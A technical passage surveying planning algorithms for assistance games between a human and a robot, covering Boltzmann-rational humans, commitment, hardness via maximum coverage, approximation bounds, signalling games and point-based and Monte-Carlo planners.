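The conditions are circular because the value of an action depends on what the robot will infer from it, and that inference depends on how likely the human is to take the action for each θ, which in turn depends on the action's value. The planner must find a fixed point, where the values and beliefs are consistent with each other, and it may find more than one.

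In the game with two buttons and two objects, suppose the right object is worth 1, the objects are equally likely and β is 5. If the robot takes each button to mean the object of the same colour, the human presses the matching button with probability $e^5/(1+e^5)$, or 99.3%. The robot's interpretation is then correct, so this is a fixed point. Taking each button to mean the object of the other colour is also a fixed point, with the same success rate. At a third, the robot always fetches the same object and they succeed half the time.

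Malik and colleagues avoid the circularity by starting from the robot's plan. A plan specifies what the robot will do after each button, so the planner can calculate the human's Q-values and probabilities directly. Trying all four plans gives 99.3% for each of the two codes and 50% for each of the two plans that ignore the button, so the planner picks one of the codes.

Fisac and colleagues tested their method on a cooking task in which both players could chop or slice ingredients but only the robot could purée tomatoes or toast bread. In one case, the human wanted soup, but the robot's initial belief favored salad. She waited for a turn instead of adding spinach. A robot that assumed she was acting as if it already knew the recipe failed to infer what she wanted. A robot that expected her to teach it inferred that she wanted soup, because someone who wanted salad would have added spinach,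 and it helped her finish the soup.

With four equally likely recipes, the success rates were:

| Human | Ignores the robot's learning | Teaches, and the robot expects it |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| Boltzmann, β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| Boltzmann, β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Rational | 71% | 100% |

At β = 5, a human who teaches and a robot that learns from her do much better than a pair whose human is perfectly rational but ignores what the robot can infer. At β = 1, the human makes so many mistakes that teaching hardly helps. These results come from simulations in which the human follows the model exactly.

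Malik and colleagues list two advantages of their method over this one. It allows for other models of human error, and it is guaranteed to be optimal, while value iteration over a grid of beliefs is not. But that guarantee comes from Theorem 1, whose proof depends on the inner maximum, so it doesn't cover a human who makes mistakes.

### When a better reply lowers the reward

The guarantee can fail when the human is Boltzmann-rational, because replacing a reply with a better one can then hurt the team, which never happens with a rational human.

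Suppose a human chooses between a good route worth 10 and a bad route. If she takes the bad route, the robot can rescue part of the trip, which makes it worth 5, or do nothing, which leaves it worth 0. Only one value of θ is possible, so the robot has nothing to learn. With β = 1:

| Robot's reply to the bad route | Chance that she takes it | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| do nothing | 0.0045% | 9.9995 |
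| rescue | 0.67% | 9.967 |

Rescuing makes the mistake half as bad but about 147 times as frequent, because a Boltzmann-rational human is less careful when less is at stake. The robot therefore does slightly better if it commits in advance to doing nothing.

The derivative of her expected reward $V$ with respect to the value of one action shows when this happens:

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial Q(a)} = \pi_H(a)\,\big[\,1 + \beta\,(Q(a) - V)\,\big].$$

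Raising an action's value lowers the expected reward whenever that value is below her average by more than $1/\beta$. In the example, improving the bad route lowers the expected reward until the route is worth about 8.7. Rescuing beats doing nothing only if it brings the bad route's value to within about 0.001 of the good route's.

Ordinary pruning does not account for this. At the robot's last step, rescuing is at least as good as doing nothing in every state, so the algorithm deletes the plan to do nothing. It then cannot build the best plan one step earlier, and returns one worth 9.967. The proof of Theorem 1 fails at the substitution step because a better reply now also changes how often the human makes the mistake.

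This pruning problem seems not to have been discussed in published work on assistance games. The closest result is from Emmons and colleagues, who show that an assistant can help a Boltzmann-rational human by making her choices more clear-cut. In their example, she picks one of two flags for a computer command. The worse flag is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show her a full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary that says only which flag is better. With the summary, she always compares an expected 4 with 0, and at β = 1 she earns about 3.93 on average. With the manual, she earns about 3.86, because she often picks the wrong flag when the better one is worth only 1. They prove that for every β there is a game in which every optimal assistant withholds information in this way. Their result differs from the route example,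 where the robot changes the outcomes of the human's actions rather than what she sees.

### Commitment

Doing nothing helps only if the human expects the robot to stick to it. Once she has taken the bad route, the robot would do better to rescue her. Fisac and colleagues' robot chooses again at every turn, so it always rescues her, and the pair earns 9.967. Without pruning, Malik and colleagues' update finds the best plan the robot could commit to. Pruning gives a result between these two, because the robot can then commit to a reply that isn't best for its current belief only if that reply is best at some other belief.

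Game theorists study the same distinction in games where a leader commits to a strategy and an error-prone follower responds. In *Computing Quantal Stackelberg Equilibrium in Extensive-Form Games*, Černý, Lisý and colleagues point out that an equilibrium without commitment is a fixed point, while finding the best commitment is a global optimisation problem, so methods for one don't work for the other. They prove that finding the best commitment in sequential games is NP-hard. The best commitment can depend heavily on how error-prone the follower is. In one example, the leader should commit to one action if the follower's sharpness is 0.33 and to the opposite action if it is 0.83. Their leader and follower can have different payoffs, so the hardness result doesn't automatically apply to assistance games.

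The route example is similarly sensitive to β. Doing nothing is better than rescuing whenever β is above about 0.18. If the robot assumes β = 1 but the human is noisier, with a true β of 0.1, doing nothing earns 7.31 and rescuing earns 8.11. Compared with rescuing, doing nothing gains about 0.03 if the model is right and loses 0.80 if β is 0.1. Unless a designer is very sure of β, rescuing seems the better choice, even though it isn't optimal under the model.

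### How much pruning can cost

The loss from pruning is bounded. Boltzmann probabilities maximise the expected Q-value plus $1/\beta$ times the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. With $n$ actions the entropy is at most $\ln n$, so the human's expected Q-value is at most $(\ln n)/\beta$ below the Q-value of her best action.

We can now repeat the substitution argument, comparing the pruned algorithm with the optimal pair for a rational human. Each human decision adds at most $(\ln n)/\beta$ to the gap. No plan for a Boltzmann-rational human earns more than that optimal pair. Over $T$ steps without discounting, the algorithm's plan therefore falls short of the best plan by at most

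$$\frac{T \ln |A^H|}{\beta}.$$

*Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Boltzmann Softmax Updates* (2019) gives a similar kind of error bound for a single agent that uses Boltzmann averages in value iteration.

With two actions the true loss is never more than about $0.28/\beta$ per decision, but it can be larger with more actions. Suppose the human has ten bad routes instead of one, and the robot's help raises the value of each from 0 to 7. At β = 1 the expected reward falls from 9.995 to 9.003.

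As β grows, the loss approaches zero, but the best plan needn't approach the plan that pruning finds. In the route example, doing nothing remains strictly better at every finite β above 0.18. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) makes the same distinction for leaders and followers. It proves that, under a mild condition, the value of the best commitment approaches its value against a rational follower, and notes that the commitment itself may still look quite different.

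### Possible repairs

Without pruning, the number of plans grows explosively. If θ is known, the planner can do less computation by keeping only the most and least valuable of the robot's available replies. This works because the human's expected reward first falls and then rises as the value of one action rises, so the robot's best reply is always one of these two. The shortcut fails when θ has several possible values, because the same reply may be the best for one and the worst for another.

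Another option is to change what the planner maximises. The soft value

$$\frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_{a^H} \exp\big(\beta\, Q_\sigma(s, \theta, a^H)\big)$$

equals the human's expected Q-value plus the entropy term, and it never falls when an action improves. It is also a maximum, taken over all the ways in which she could randomise, so the proof of Theorem 1 works again and pruning is safe. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives this value from a set of axioms. One of them, monotonicity, requires that improving an option never makes a choice less valuable. Pitis notes that the plain average violates this and interprets the entropy term as the value of being able to choose.

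But the soft value differs from the reward the team collects. In the route example, the soft value is 10.00005 if the robot does nothing and 10.0067 if it rescues, even though doing nothing has the higher expected reward. Maximizing the soft value would therefore be wrong for a designer who cares only about expected reward, though a designer who wants the robot to rescue people may prefer it.

In games without a fixed end, the extended update can also have more than one fixed point. Ordinary value iteration converges to one answer because a maximum is a non-expansion, which means it never increases the largest difference between two sets of values. Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, show that the Boltzmann average lacks this property. In their two-state, single-agent example, with a discount factor of 0.98 and β = 16.55, value iteration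 has two fixed points and can converge to either. An assistance game reduces to such a single-agent problem when θ is known and the robot can't affect anything, so the same can happen there. Asadi and Littman propose mellowmax, which is the soft value minus $(\ln n)/\beta$. It is a non-expansion and never decreases when an action improves, so it fixes both problems, but it too replaces the expected reward under a fixed β with a different quantity.

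## One-round games: a hardness proof, an approximation and an easy class

In the smallest assistance games, the human sees her θ and acts once, the robot sees her action and replies, and the game ends. The supplies game has this form. Finding the best policy pair is NP-hard even in games of this form, which have no long horizon and no chance events.

Control theorists faced a similar computational difficulty decades ago. In *Intractable Problems in Control Theory*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1986) studied a team problem posed by Hans Witsenhausen, in which two controllers act once each and the first one's action affects what the second one sees. They proved that a discrete version is NP-complete, which explained why earlier attempts to compute a solution had failed.

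### Goals, labels and sets

For assistance games, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove hardness using maximum coverage, a standard problem in computer science. The input is a list of sets and a number *k*, and the task is to choose *k* of the sets that together contain as many elements as possible. Any such problem becomes a one-round game:

- Each element is a possible goal θ, and all goals are equally likely.
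- Each set is a robot action.
- The human has *k* actions, which serve only as labels.
- The team earns 1 if the robot's set contains the goal, and 0 otherwise.

A robot policy assigns a set to each label, so it uses at most *k* sets. A human who knows this policy sends a label whose set contains her goal, if there is one. The team therefore succeeds for exactly the goals that the robot's sets cover, so the best policy pair gives the best choice of *k* sets.

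Suppose there are six goals, two labels and three sets: {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {2,3,4,5}.

| Sets the robot uses | Goals covered | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| {1,2,3} and {4,5,6} | 6 | 1 |
| {2,3,4,5} and either other set | 5 | 0.83 |
| {2,3,4,5} for both labels | 4 | 0.67 |

A greedy method always adds the set that covers the most new goals. Here it starts with {2,3,4,5}. Either remaining set then adds only one goal, so the method covers five in total. The optimal choice is the other two sets, which together cover all six.

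Improving one player's policy at a time can also stop at five. Suppose the robot answers label 1 with {2,3,4,5} and label 2 with {1,2,3}, while the human sends label 1 for goals 2 to 5 and label 2 for goals 1 and 6. Neither player can do better alone, so whether they get past five depends on how the human breaks ties. She would earn the same by sending label 2 for goals 1 to 3 and label 1 for the rest. The robot would then do better to answer label 1 with {4,5,6}, which would bring the pair to the optimum.

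The human has fewer labels than goals, so some goals must share a label, and deciding which is the hard part. The hardness doesn't come from the trade-off between informing the robot and getting work done, because the labels don't affect the reward. Randomising doesn't help, because for any human policy the robot can quickly find a single best reply to each label.

### One backup can be hard

The earlier PSPACE-hardness proof needed games of many steps. The coverage game shows that a single step of planning can already be hard. Consider a planner partway through value iteration that has kept a set Γ of later robot plans and wants the best new plan for just one belief $b$. If the human's action only serves as a signal, then, leaving out the discount factor, the planner has to solve

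$$\max_{v:\,A^H \to \Gamma}\; \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, \max_{a^H} \alpha_{v(a^H)}(\theta).$$

In the coverage game, Γ contains one alpha-vector for each set, with 1 for every goal in the set and 0 for all others. When $b$ is uniform, evaluating the formula means solving the maximum coverage problem. An exact backup at one belief is therefore NP-hard if both Θ and the human's set of actions can grow.

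Ordinary POMDPs don't have this difficulty. According to *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* (2011), a point-based planner can update the values at all its selected beliefs in polynomial time. The chance of each observation doesn't depend on what the agent will do later, so the planner can choose the best later plan for each observation separately. In an assistance game, changing the robot's reply to one label also changes when the human uses the others. For example, answering label 2 with {4,5,6} adds three goals if the robot answers label 1 with {1,2,3}, but only one if it answers label 1 with {2,3,4,5}.

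The backup formula Malik and colleagues give for their point-based planner does choose a later plan separately for each human action. Choosing this way takes polynomial time, so the formula can't be exact in every game unless P = NP. Read literally, it gives 0.67 in the six-goal game. It calculates the human's choice as if the robot would respond the same way to both labels, which makes the labels useless.

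An exact planner can search in two ways:

| Search | Options at one belief | Six-goal game |
|---|---|---|
| list the human's decision rules, then find the best reply to each action | $\lvert A^H\rvert^{\lvert\Theta\rvert}$ | 2⁶ = 64 |
| list the robot's replies, then find the best action for each θ | $\lvert\Gamma\rvert^{\lvert A^H\rvert}$ | 3² = 9 |

Either search takes little computation if its exponent is small. With 1,000 goals, two labels and 50 later plans, there are 2,500 combinations of replies but 2¹⁰⁰⁰ decision rules. With three goals, twenty human actions and 50 later plans, there are 8,000 decision rules and about 10³⁴ combinations of replies. The modified Bellman update lists replies, so it can be the worse choice for a single belief in a game with few goals and many human actions.

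### Guaranteeing 63% of the optimum

Approximate solutions are easier to find. Feige's *Approximation Thresholds for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* reports that the greedy method always covers at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best choice of sets covers, and that guaranteeing any better ratio is NP-hard.

In most one-round games the human's actions also affect the reward, so they aren't interchangeable labels. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues handle this by treating a robot policy as a set of pairs, each made up of a human action and the robot's reply to it. In the supplies game, one such pair is "two staples, then 90 staples". A policy can contain only one pair for each human action. Mathematicians call this kind of constraint a partition matroid: the items fall into groups, and a valid selection takes at most a fixed number from each. With a known prior, a set $S$ of pairs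 is worth

$$V(S) = \sum_\theta P_0(\theta)\, \max_{(a^H,\, a^R) \in S} R(a^H, a^R; \theta).$$

$V$ uses a maximum because the human picks the best available pair for her θ, as in the modified Bellman update. If rewards are never negative, adding a pair never lowers $V$. The function is also submodular, meaning that a new pair adds the same or less as $S$ grows. For example, {4,5,6} covers three goals alone but adds only one after {2,3,4,5}.

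Because of these properties, the greedy method always earns at least half the optimum in a one-round game. Whenever it picks a reply to a human action, the optimal reply to that action is also available and would add no more than the reply it picks. By submodularity, adding all the optimal replies to the finished greedy policy would therefore add no more than that policy already earns.

The greedy method can earn as little as half the optimal reward. Suppose two goals are equally likely, the human can go left or right, and the robot can reply with *x* or *y*. "Left, *x*" and "right, *x*" earn 1 for the first goal, "left, *y*" earns 1 for the second, and everything else earns 0. The three pairs that earn a reward are tied at first, so the greedy method may start with any of them. If it takes "left, *x*", it can no longer add "left, *y*" and earns 0.5 on average. The optimal policy combines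 "left, *y*" with "right, *x*" and always earns 1.

To get back to 63%, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues first allow fractional replies. Each possible reply to a human action gets a weight, and the weights for each action add up to 1. With rewards of 0 and 1, their relaxed objective counts a goal as fully covered once the action-reply pairs that achieve it have a total weight of at least 1. This objective is concave, so a computer can maximise it efficiently, and its maximum is at least the true optimum. The algorithm then uses the weights to draw replies at random, which gives an actual policy.

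In the six-goal game, suppose {1,2,3} and {4,5,6} each have weight 1/2 under both labels. Every goal has a total weight of 1, so the relaxed value is 1. If the algorithm draws a reply for each label independently, it covers any given goal with probability 1 − (1/2)² = 3/4. With *k* labels and a weight of 1/*k* under each, the probability is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{k}\right)^k,$$

which falls towards 1 − 1/e as *k* grows. No other way of spreading the weight does worse, so the expected reward is always at least 63% of the optimum.

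This guarantee doesn't weaken as the number of goals grows, unlike the guarantee of $1/|\Theta|$ for longer games, but it holds only for a single round. A planner that used the same approximation at every step could lose 37% each time, so after five human moves the guarantee would be about 10%. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues list long interactions with a fixed preference as one of the extensions they leave open.

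### Learning over many rounds

Their main subject is the repeated game in which the preference can change between rounds. It lasts $T$ rounds. The whole sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins, but the players don't know how often each one will occur.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by assistance regret. If $r_t$ is the reward in round $t$, the regret is

$$\alpha \max_{\pi^H,\, \pi^R} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(\pi^H, \pi^R) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(\pi^H_t, \pi^R_t).$$

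The first sum is what the best fixed policy pair, chosen with hindsight, would have earned, and the second is what the players earned. The factor α sets the target as a fraction of the best pair's reward, here 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the players' average reward eventually reaches at least that fraction of the best pair's.

The human sees every preference, so she can privately run the central algorithm for both players and carry out her half of its plan. The robot doesn't know the plan. It runs a separate learning algorithm for each human action and learns from the rewards which reply works best. The plan must change rarely enough to give the robot time to learn, and the robot must adapt quickly when it does change. The central algorithm uses the same random draw in every round to turn weights into policies, so the plan can change only when the weights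 change.

If we ignore logarithmic factors and the sizes of the action sets, the plan changes about $\sqrt{T}$ times. A robot that has to relearn its policy $p$ times has a total regret of about $\sqrt{Tp}$, so $p = \sqrt{T}$ gives a regret of order $T^{3/4}$.

The players can reduce this to about $\sqrt{T}$ if they agree beforehand on a code that translates strings of human actions into complete robot policies, and on a random string that marks the start of a message. Whenever the plan changes, the human plays the marker and then the code for the robot's new policy. With four actions each, the robot has 4⁴ = 256 policies, so four human actions are enough to specify one. In a game of a million rounds, the marker is twenty actions long, so each message takes 24 rounds. The players may earn nothing during those rounds, but the robot no longer has to relearn by trial and error. The chance that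 the marker appears by accident during the game is at most $1/T$.

No algorithm can improve on $\sqrt{T}$ by more than logarithmic factors, even when the human has only one action. It is an open question whether players can achieve $\sqrt{T}$ without first agreeing on a code.

After a million rounds, $T^{3/4}$ corresponds to an average loss of about 3% per round and $\sqrt{T}$ to 0.1%, but these figures leave out large factors. With four actions each and the unspecified constants set to 1, the full bound with a shared map guarantees nothing until about 80 million rounds, and the one without a map guarantees nothing until roughly 240 billion. The algorithms may do far better in practice, but Ananthakrishnan and colleagues report no experiments. They say the dependence on the number of actions may be loose.

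The guarantees also require that preferences don't depend on what the players did earlier. Suppose the robot has to name one of three preferences, the human can send one of two labels, and an adversary chooses each preference after studying the earlier rounds. Some fixed pair of strategies succeeds in at least two thirds of the rounds. But because the human and the robot randomise independently, the adversary can always find a preference that they will communicate successfully at most half the time. They therefore fall behind the best pair by at least one sixth per round on average. This rules out matching the best pair but not reaching the 63% target, which the same argument rules out when there are five preferences and four labels.

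### Why efficient learners can't beat 63%

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient learning algorithm can reach a target above 1 − 1/e in every game unless RP = NP. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that have a fast randomised test that can err only when the true answer is yes. In that case the test returns yes with at least some fixed probability, so repeating it makes a missed yes as unlikely as desired. Most complexity theorists believe that RP is smaller than NP.

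The proof uses the fact that it is NP-hard to distinguish coverage problems where some *k* sets cover everything from those where no *k* sets cover more than slightly over 63%. Suppose an efficient learner could reach a higher target. We could run it on the corresponding game with randomly drawn goals, calculate the true value of each policy pair it used, and conclude that some *k* sets cover everything if any pair scored clearly above 63%. If no *k* sets covered that much, no pair could pass. If some *k* sets covered everything, at least one pair would pass with a fixed probability, because the learner's average reward would have to be high. The procedure would therefore be a fast randomised test for an NP-hard problem.

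The limit applies to algorithms that must work for every one-round game. When the human has only a few actions, a planner can list all the robot's replies and find the exact optimum.

### Games in which signalling is free

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac look instead for games where a very simple method is exactly optimal, even over a long horizon. In their games, each time step is a one-round game, and the method imagines four players, each responding to the one before:

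1. An expert human acts as if she were alone, and picks at random among equally good actions.
2. A literal robot assumes that the human is this expert, updates its belief and replies, with occasional mistakes.
3. A teaching human knows how the literal robot will respond and picks the action that earns the most.
4. A pragmatic robot assumes that the human is this teacher, updates its belief and replies.

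The real robot behaves like the fourth player. Both robots and the teacher judge actions as though everyone will know the goal from the next step on. QMDP, an approximation for ordinary POMDPs, makes the same assumption. The assumption is usually too optimistic, but it is exact if the teacher's action always reveals her goal.

A game is action-separable at a given state and belief if it meets two conditions when humans and robots make almost no mistakes:

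- Every goal has its own best actions for the teaching human, and none of them is also best for another goal.
- After any of those actions, the team can still earn as much as if both players had known the goal from the start.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that the teacher and the pragmatic robot are then an optimal pair for the whole game. The first condition ensures that the robot is certain of the goal after one action, and the second ensures that giving the signal loses no reward. The players therefore earn as much as a fully informed team, and no policy pair can earn more.

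Their algorithm computes the first three players' behaviour at the current state and belief, checks both conditions, and then either returns the list of signals or reports failure. Its running time is proportional to $|\Theta|\,|A^H|\,|A^R|$. With four goals and four actions per player, that product is 64, while the coordinator has 4⁴ × 4 = 1,024 actions at every step. This running time excludes computing the values for a fully informed team, which requires solving one MDP per goal.

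A signal that would waste a human's time if she worked alone can do the team no harm. In the optimal solution that Malik and colleagues describe for the kitchen with two recipes, the robot starts with meat, and the human then makes tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Waiting would slow her down if she were alone, but the sandwich takes only three moves and the team has four.

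### Building one of two shapes

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac illustrate their method with toy blocks. Two blocks already stand one on top of the other, and the human and then the robot each add one more. The human wants either a wide shape, which needs two blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1:

| Human's block, robot's block | If she wants wide | If she wants tall |
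|---|---|---|
| side, side | 2 | 0 |
| side, top | 0 | 2 |
| top, side | 0 | 2 |
| top, top | −2 | 0 |

An expert who wants the wide shape always places her block at the side. One who wants the tall shape can start with either block, so she places it at the side half the time. If the literal robot initially gives the wide shape a probability of $b$, then seeing a side block raises it to

$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

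The robot adds a second side block only if this probability is above 1/2, which requires $b$ to be above 1/3. Below that, a human who wants the wide shape can't get it, because the robot completes the tall shape after either move. If she places a side block, the robot adds one on top. If she places a top block, the robot becomes certain she wants the tall shape and adds one at the side.

Take $b = 0.2$ and a literal robot that makes Boltzmann-rational errors with a sharpness of 1. The teaching human can then expect:

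| Human's block | If she wants wide | If she wants tall |
|---|---|---|
| side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

The human places a side block for the wide shape and a top block for the tall one. The pragmatic robot accounts for this, so it can tell the goals apart whatever its initial belief, and the team always earns 2. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this robot corrigible, meaning that the human can always steer it to the outcome she wants.

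The calculation depends on the literal robot making mistakes. If it never made any and $b$ were below 1/3, the human would earn 0 with either block if she wanted the wide shape and 2 with either if she wanted the tall one, so she would have no reason to prefer one signal. With a sharpness of 10 instead of 1, the teacher who wants the wide shape gains only about 0.0025 by choosing the side block. A perfectly rational teacher would still choose it every time, but one who sometimes errs would choose almost at random.

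The pragmatic robot's belief also depends on how rational it assumes the teacher is. If the literal robot's sharpness is 1 and the teacher's is 5, a side block raises the pragmatic robot's belief in the wide shape from 20% to 71%. If the teacher's sharpness is also 1, the belief rises only to 31% and the robot still builds the tall shape.

The robot doesn't need to infer anything in this example. The pragmatic robot places its block at the side whichever signal it sees, because both shapes need at least one side block. A robot that always did this without tracking a belief would earn the same reward.

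The pragmatic robot can also do worse than the literal one if the human isn't teaching. At $b = 0.2$, an expert who ignores what the robot can learn earns 1.6 on average with the literal robot and 1.2 with the pragmatic one. When she wants the tall shape, she places a side block half the time, and the pragmatic robot then adds another. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that even with a wrong model of the human, a pragmatic robot responds more to what she does and so gives her more control. They tested their method only by calculating beliefs for simulated players.

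### How restrictive the conditions are

Every goal needs its own signal, so an action-separable game must have at least as many human actions as goals. A kitchen with ten recipes and four human actions doesn't qualify, and neither does the earlier game with four objects and two signals.

Even a tiny loss of reward from signalling disqualifies a game. In the supplies game with three possible preferences, a human at θ = 0.48 gives up 0.04 by making one of each item. The team then earns 51 instead of the 51.04 it would earn if the robot already knew θ, so the algorithm reports failure. But the same four-player reasoning still finds the optimal pair. An expert who very rarely errs is more likely to make one of each at θ = 0.48 than at the other two preferences, because the error loses the least reward there. The literal robot therefore replies with 50 of each, and the teacher adopts the signal.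 So the two conditions are not necessary for optimality, though they are sufficient.

Having signals that don't reduce the reward isn't enough by itself either. In the earlier game with a blue and a red button, pressing a button doesn't reduce the reward, and there are as many buttons as objects. But an expert who ignores the robot has no reason to prefer either button, so the literal robot learns nothing from her choice, and the teacher then has no reason to prefer either one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's method needs some actions to be more useful than others for the task itself, so that both players can use the difference to settle on the same code.

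A game can also become action-separable partway through. In the block task, the human's first block reveals nothing, because both shapes start with the same block. The conditions hold only once two blocks are in place.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave for future work the case where one action is best for several goals and so only narrows down the possibilities. Games with fewer human actions than goals need such signals, and choosing which goals should share an action makes the coverage game hard.

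## Point-based and sampling planners for the joint problem

Most assistance games last longer than one round and have no free signals, and exact value iteration can solve only very small ones of this kind. Planners for larger POMDPs usually either compute values only at selected beliefs (point-based planners) or estimate values from simulated play (sampling planners). Malik and colleagues adapted one planner of each type to the joint problem, in which the planner chooses both players' policies.

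### Point-based value iteration

Point-based value iteration (PBVI) stores a list of beliefs and at most one alpha-vector for each. To update the vector at a belief $b$, it works backwards one step:

1. For every action, observation and stored vector, calculate what it is worth, from each hidden state, to take that action, see that observation and then follow that vector's plan.
2. For each action, choose the best later plan at $b$ separately for each observation. Add these values to the immediate reward, which gives one candidate vector per action.
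3. Keep the candidate that is worth most at $b$.

Most of the saving comes from the separate choices in step 2. With four actions, four observations and 100 stored vectors, an exact backup forms 4 × 100⁴ = 400 million new vectors. PBVI compares 4 × 4 × 100 = 1,600 options at each belief and keeps one vector.

The planner then adds beliefs to its list. Malik and colleagues' version simulates one step from each stored belief with every robot action and adds the resulting belief farthest from those already on the list. The planner alternates between adding beliefs and updating values, so a designer can stop it at any time and use the best plan so far. *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* reports solving problems with about 1,000 states, ten times as many as more traditional methods could handle.

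Point-based planners lose accuracy away from the stored beliefs. In the earlier kitchen example with a random-picking human, plan A was worth 1 for a sandwich and 0.5 for soup, and plan B the reverse. A planner whose only stored belief gives the sandwich a probability of 0.7 keeps A and discards B. If the robot later gives the sandwich a probability of 0.2, A is worth 0.6, while B would be worth 0.9.

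This loss can't exceed the largest difference between the two vectors times the distance between the two beliefs, measured by adding up the differences in probability. Here that is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, compared with an actual loss of 0.3. Such losses add up over the steps of the game, with later ones discounted, which gives PBVI's error bound:

$$\text{error} \le \frac{(R_{\max} - R_{\min})\,\delta_B}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

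$\delta_B$ is the largest distance from any reachable belief to the nearest stored one. The bound is loose. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.95$, it equals $400\,\delta_B$. In a kitchen where the players earn at most 1 in total, it is uninformative unless $\delta_B$ is below 0.0025.

Only finitely many beliefs can arise in an assistance game with a rational human. A planner that stores them all has $\delta_B = 0$, so planning only at the stored beliefs introduces no error.

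### POMCP

Silver and Veness introduced partially observable Monte-Carlo planning (POMCP) in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*. POMCP plans during play from the current situation and needs only a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a next state, an observation and a reward.

POMCP stores a tree of possible histories. Each node $h$ holds a visit count $N(h)$, an average reward $V(h)$ and a collection of sampled hidden states, called particles, which stand in for the exact belief. One simulation works as follows:

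1. Draw a hidden state from the particles at the root.
2. At each node already in the tree, choose the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$V(ha) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{N(ha)}}.$$

3. Run the simulator for one step and move to the node for the observation it returns.
4. On reaching a history that isn't in the tree, add a node for it and play on with random actions.
5. Update the averages and counts along the path, and add the simulated states to the particles.

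The square-root term is a bonus for actions that the search has rarely tried. Suppose a node has 100 visits and $c = 1$. An action with an average of 0.6 after 50 tries scores 0.90, while one with an average of 0.2 after four tries scores 1.27, so the search tries the second action again. After enough simulations, the agent takes the action with the highest average. It then observes what happens, makes the matching node the new root and discards the rest of the tree.

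Silver and Veness prove that the estimates converge to the optimal values if the belief at the root is correct, with a bias that shrinks in proportion to $\log N(h)/N(h)$. They tested POMCP on a version of Battleship with about 10¹⁸ states and a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶. POMCP never lists the states, and the number of samples it needs depends on how hard the decision is rather than on how many states there are.

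Particles can run out, however, if few of them match what the agent sees. Silver and Veness deal with this by adding altered copies of existing particles. Losing particles matters in an assistance game because θ never changes, so once a recipe has disappeared from the particles, further simulation can't bring it back. If there are only a few recipes, the planner can avoid the problem by tracking the belief over θ exactly.

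A large number of actions is a more serious obstacle, since the search has to try each action at every node before it can compare them. With four recipes and four ingredients, the coordinator has 5⁴ × 5 = 3,125 actions. A search with 30,000 simulations can try each one fewer than ten times on average at the root, and there are almost ten million sequences of two actions.

### A point-based backup for two players

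Malik and colleagues adapt PBVI by computing the human's Q-values inside the backup, so the planner no longer has to list her decision rules. Their formula still follows step 2 of ordinary PBVI and chooses the robot's later plan separately for each human action:

$$V(b) = \max_{a^R} \Big[ \sum_s R(s)\,b(s) + \gamma \sum_{a^H} \max_{\alpha} \sum_{s,\,s'} T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)\; \pi_H(a^H \mid Q_\alpha)\; \alpha(s')\, b(s) \Big].$$

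(The printed version has $\alpha(s)$, which must be a typo for $\alpha(s')$.) Read literally, the term $\pi_H(a^H \mid Q_\alpha)$ has the human choose as if the robot will follow the single plan $\alpha$ whatever she does. The formula can use a different plan for her next action, and she then expects that one instead.

As a result, her action probabilities need not add up to 1. Suppose she puts down a red or a blue left shoe, the robot then adds a red or a blue right shoe, and a matching pair earns 1. There is only one possible θ and no discounting. For the action "red", the formula selects the plan "add red", under which she chooses red with probability 1, and counts a value of 1. For "blue", it selects "add blue", under which she chooses blue with probability 1, and counts another 1. The total is 2, twice what the players can earn. The same formula gave too low a value in the six-goal coverage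 game, so its errors can go in either direction.

The pseudocode in the paper's appendix differs again. It loops over the later plans one at a time, but its line for the Q-values uses a separate plan $v(a^H)$ for each human action and never defines $v$. If $v$ is the same plan for every action, the computed value can't exceed what the players can achieve, but the robot never responds to what the human does.

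A well-defined backup has to choose the robot's complete list of replies before calculating the human's behaviour. At each belief, it can try every robot action with every such list, apply the modified Bellman update, and keep the best vector. This means checking up to $|A^R| \cdot |\Gamma|^{|A^H|}$ candidates, and it gives the correct value of 1 in the shoe game. The previous section's hardness result shows that no shortcut can always avoid a large search.

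According to Malik and colleagues' Theorem 3, their adapted PBVI has the same error bound as the original. For a rational human, the well-defined backup does satisfy this bound, because it finds the same best value at each belief as ordinary PBVI on the coordinator POMDP. The printed formula violates the bound in the shoe game, where a planner can store every reachable belief, so the bound is 0, but the formula is off by 1. The theorem's proof treats the later plan as a fixed part of the hidden state, but the robot chooses that plan and can choose a different one after each human action.

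The proof also requires each backup to be a contraction, meaning it shrinks differences between value functions. Boltzmann averages can violate this, so the bound doesn't automatically extend to a human who makes mistakes.

### Running estimates at the human's nodes

The adaptation of POMCP gives the human her own nodes in the search tree. After each history and robot action, the planner keeps a count and an average value for every pair of θ and human action. In each simulation, it takes θ from the sampled state and chooses the human's action using the value estimates for that θ plus the usual bonus for rarely tried actions. The robot's nodes work as before, except that the robot chooses only its own action.

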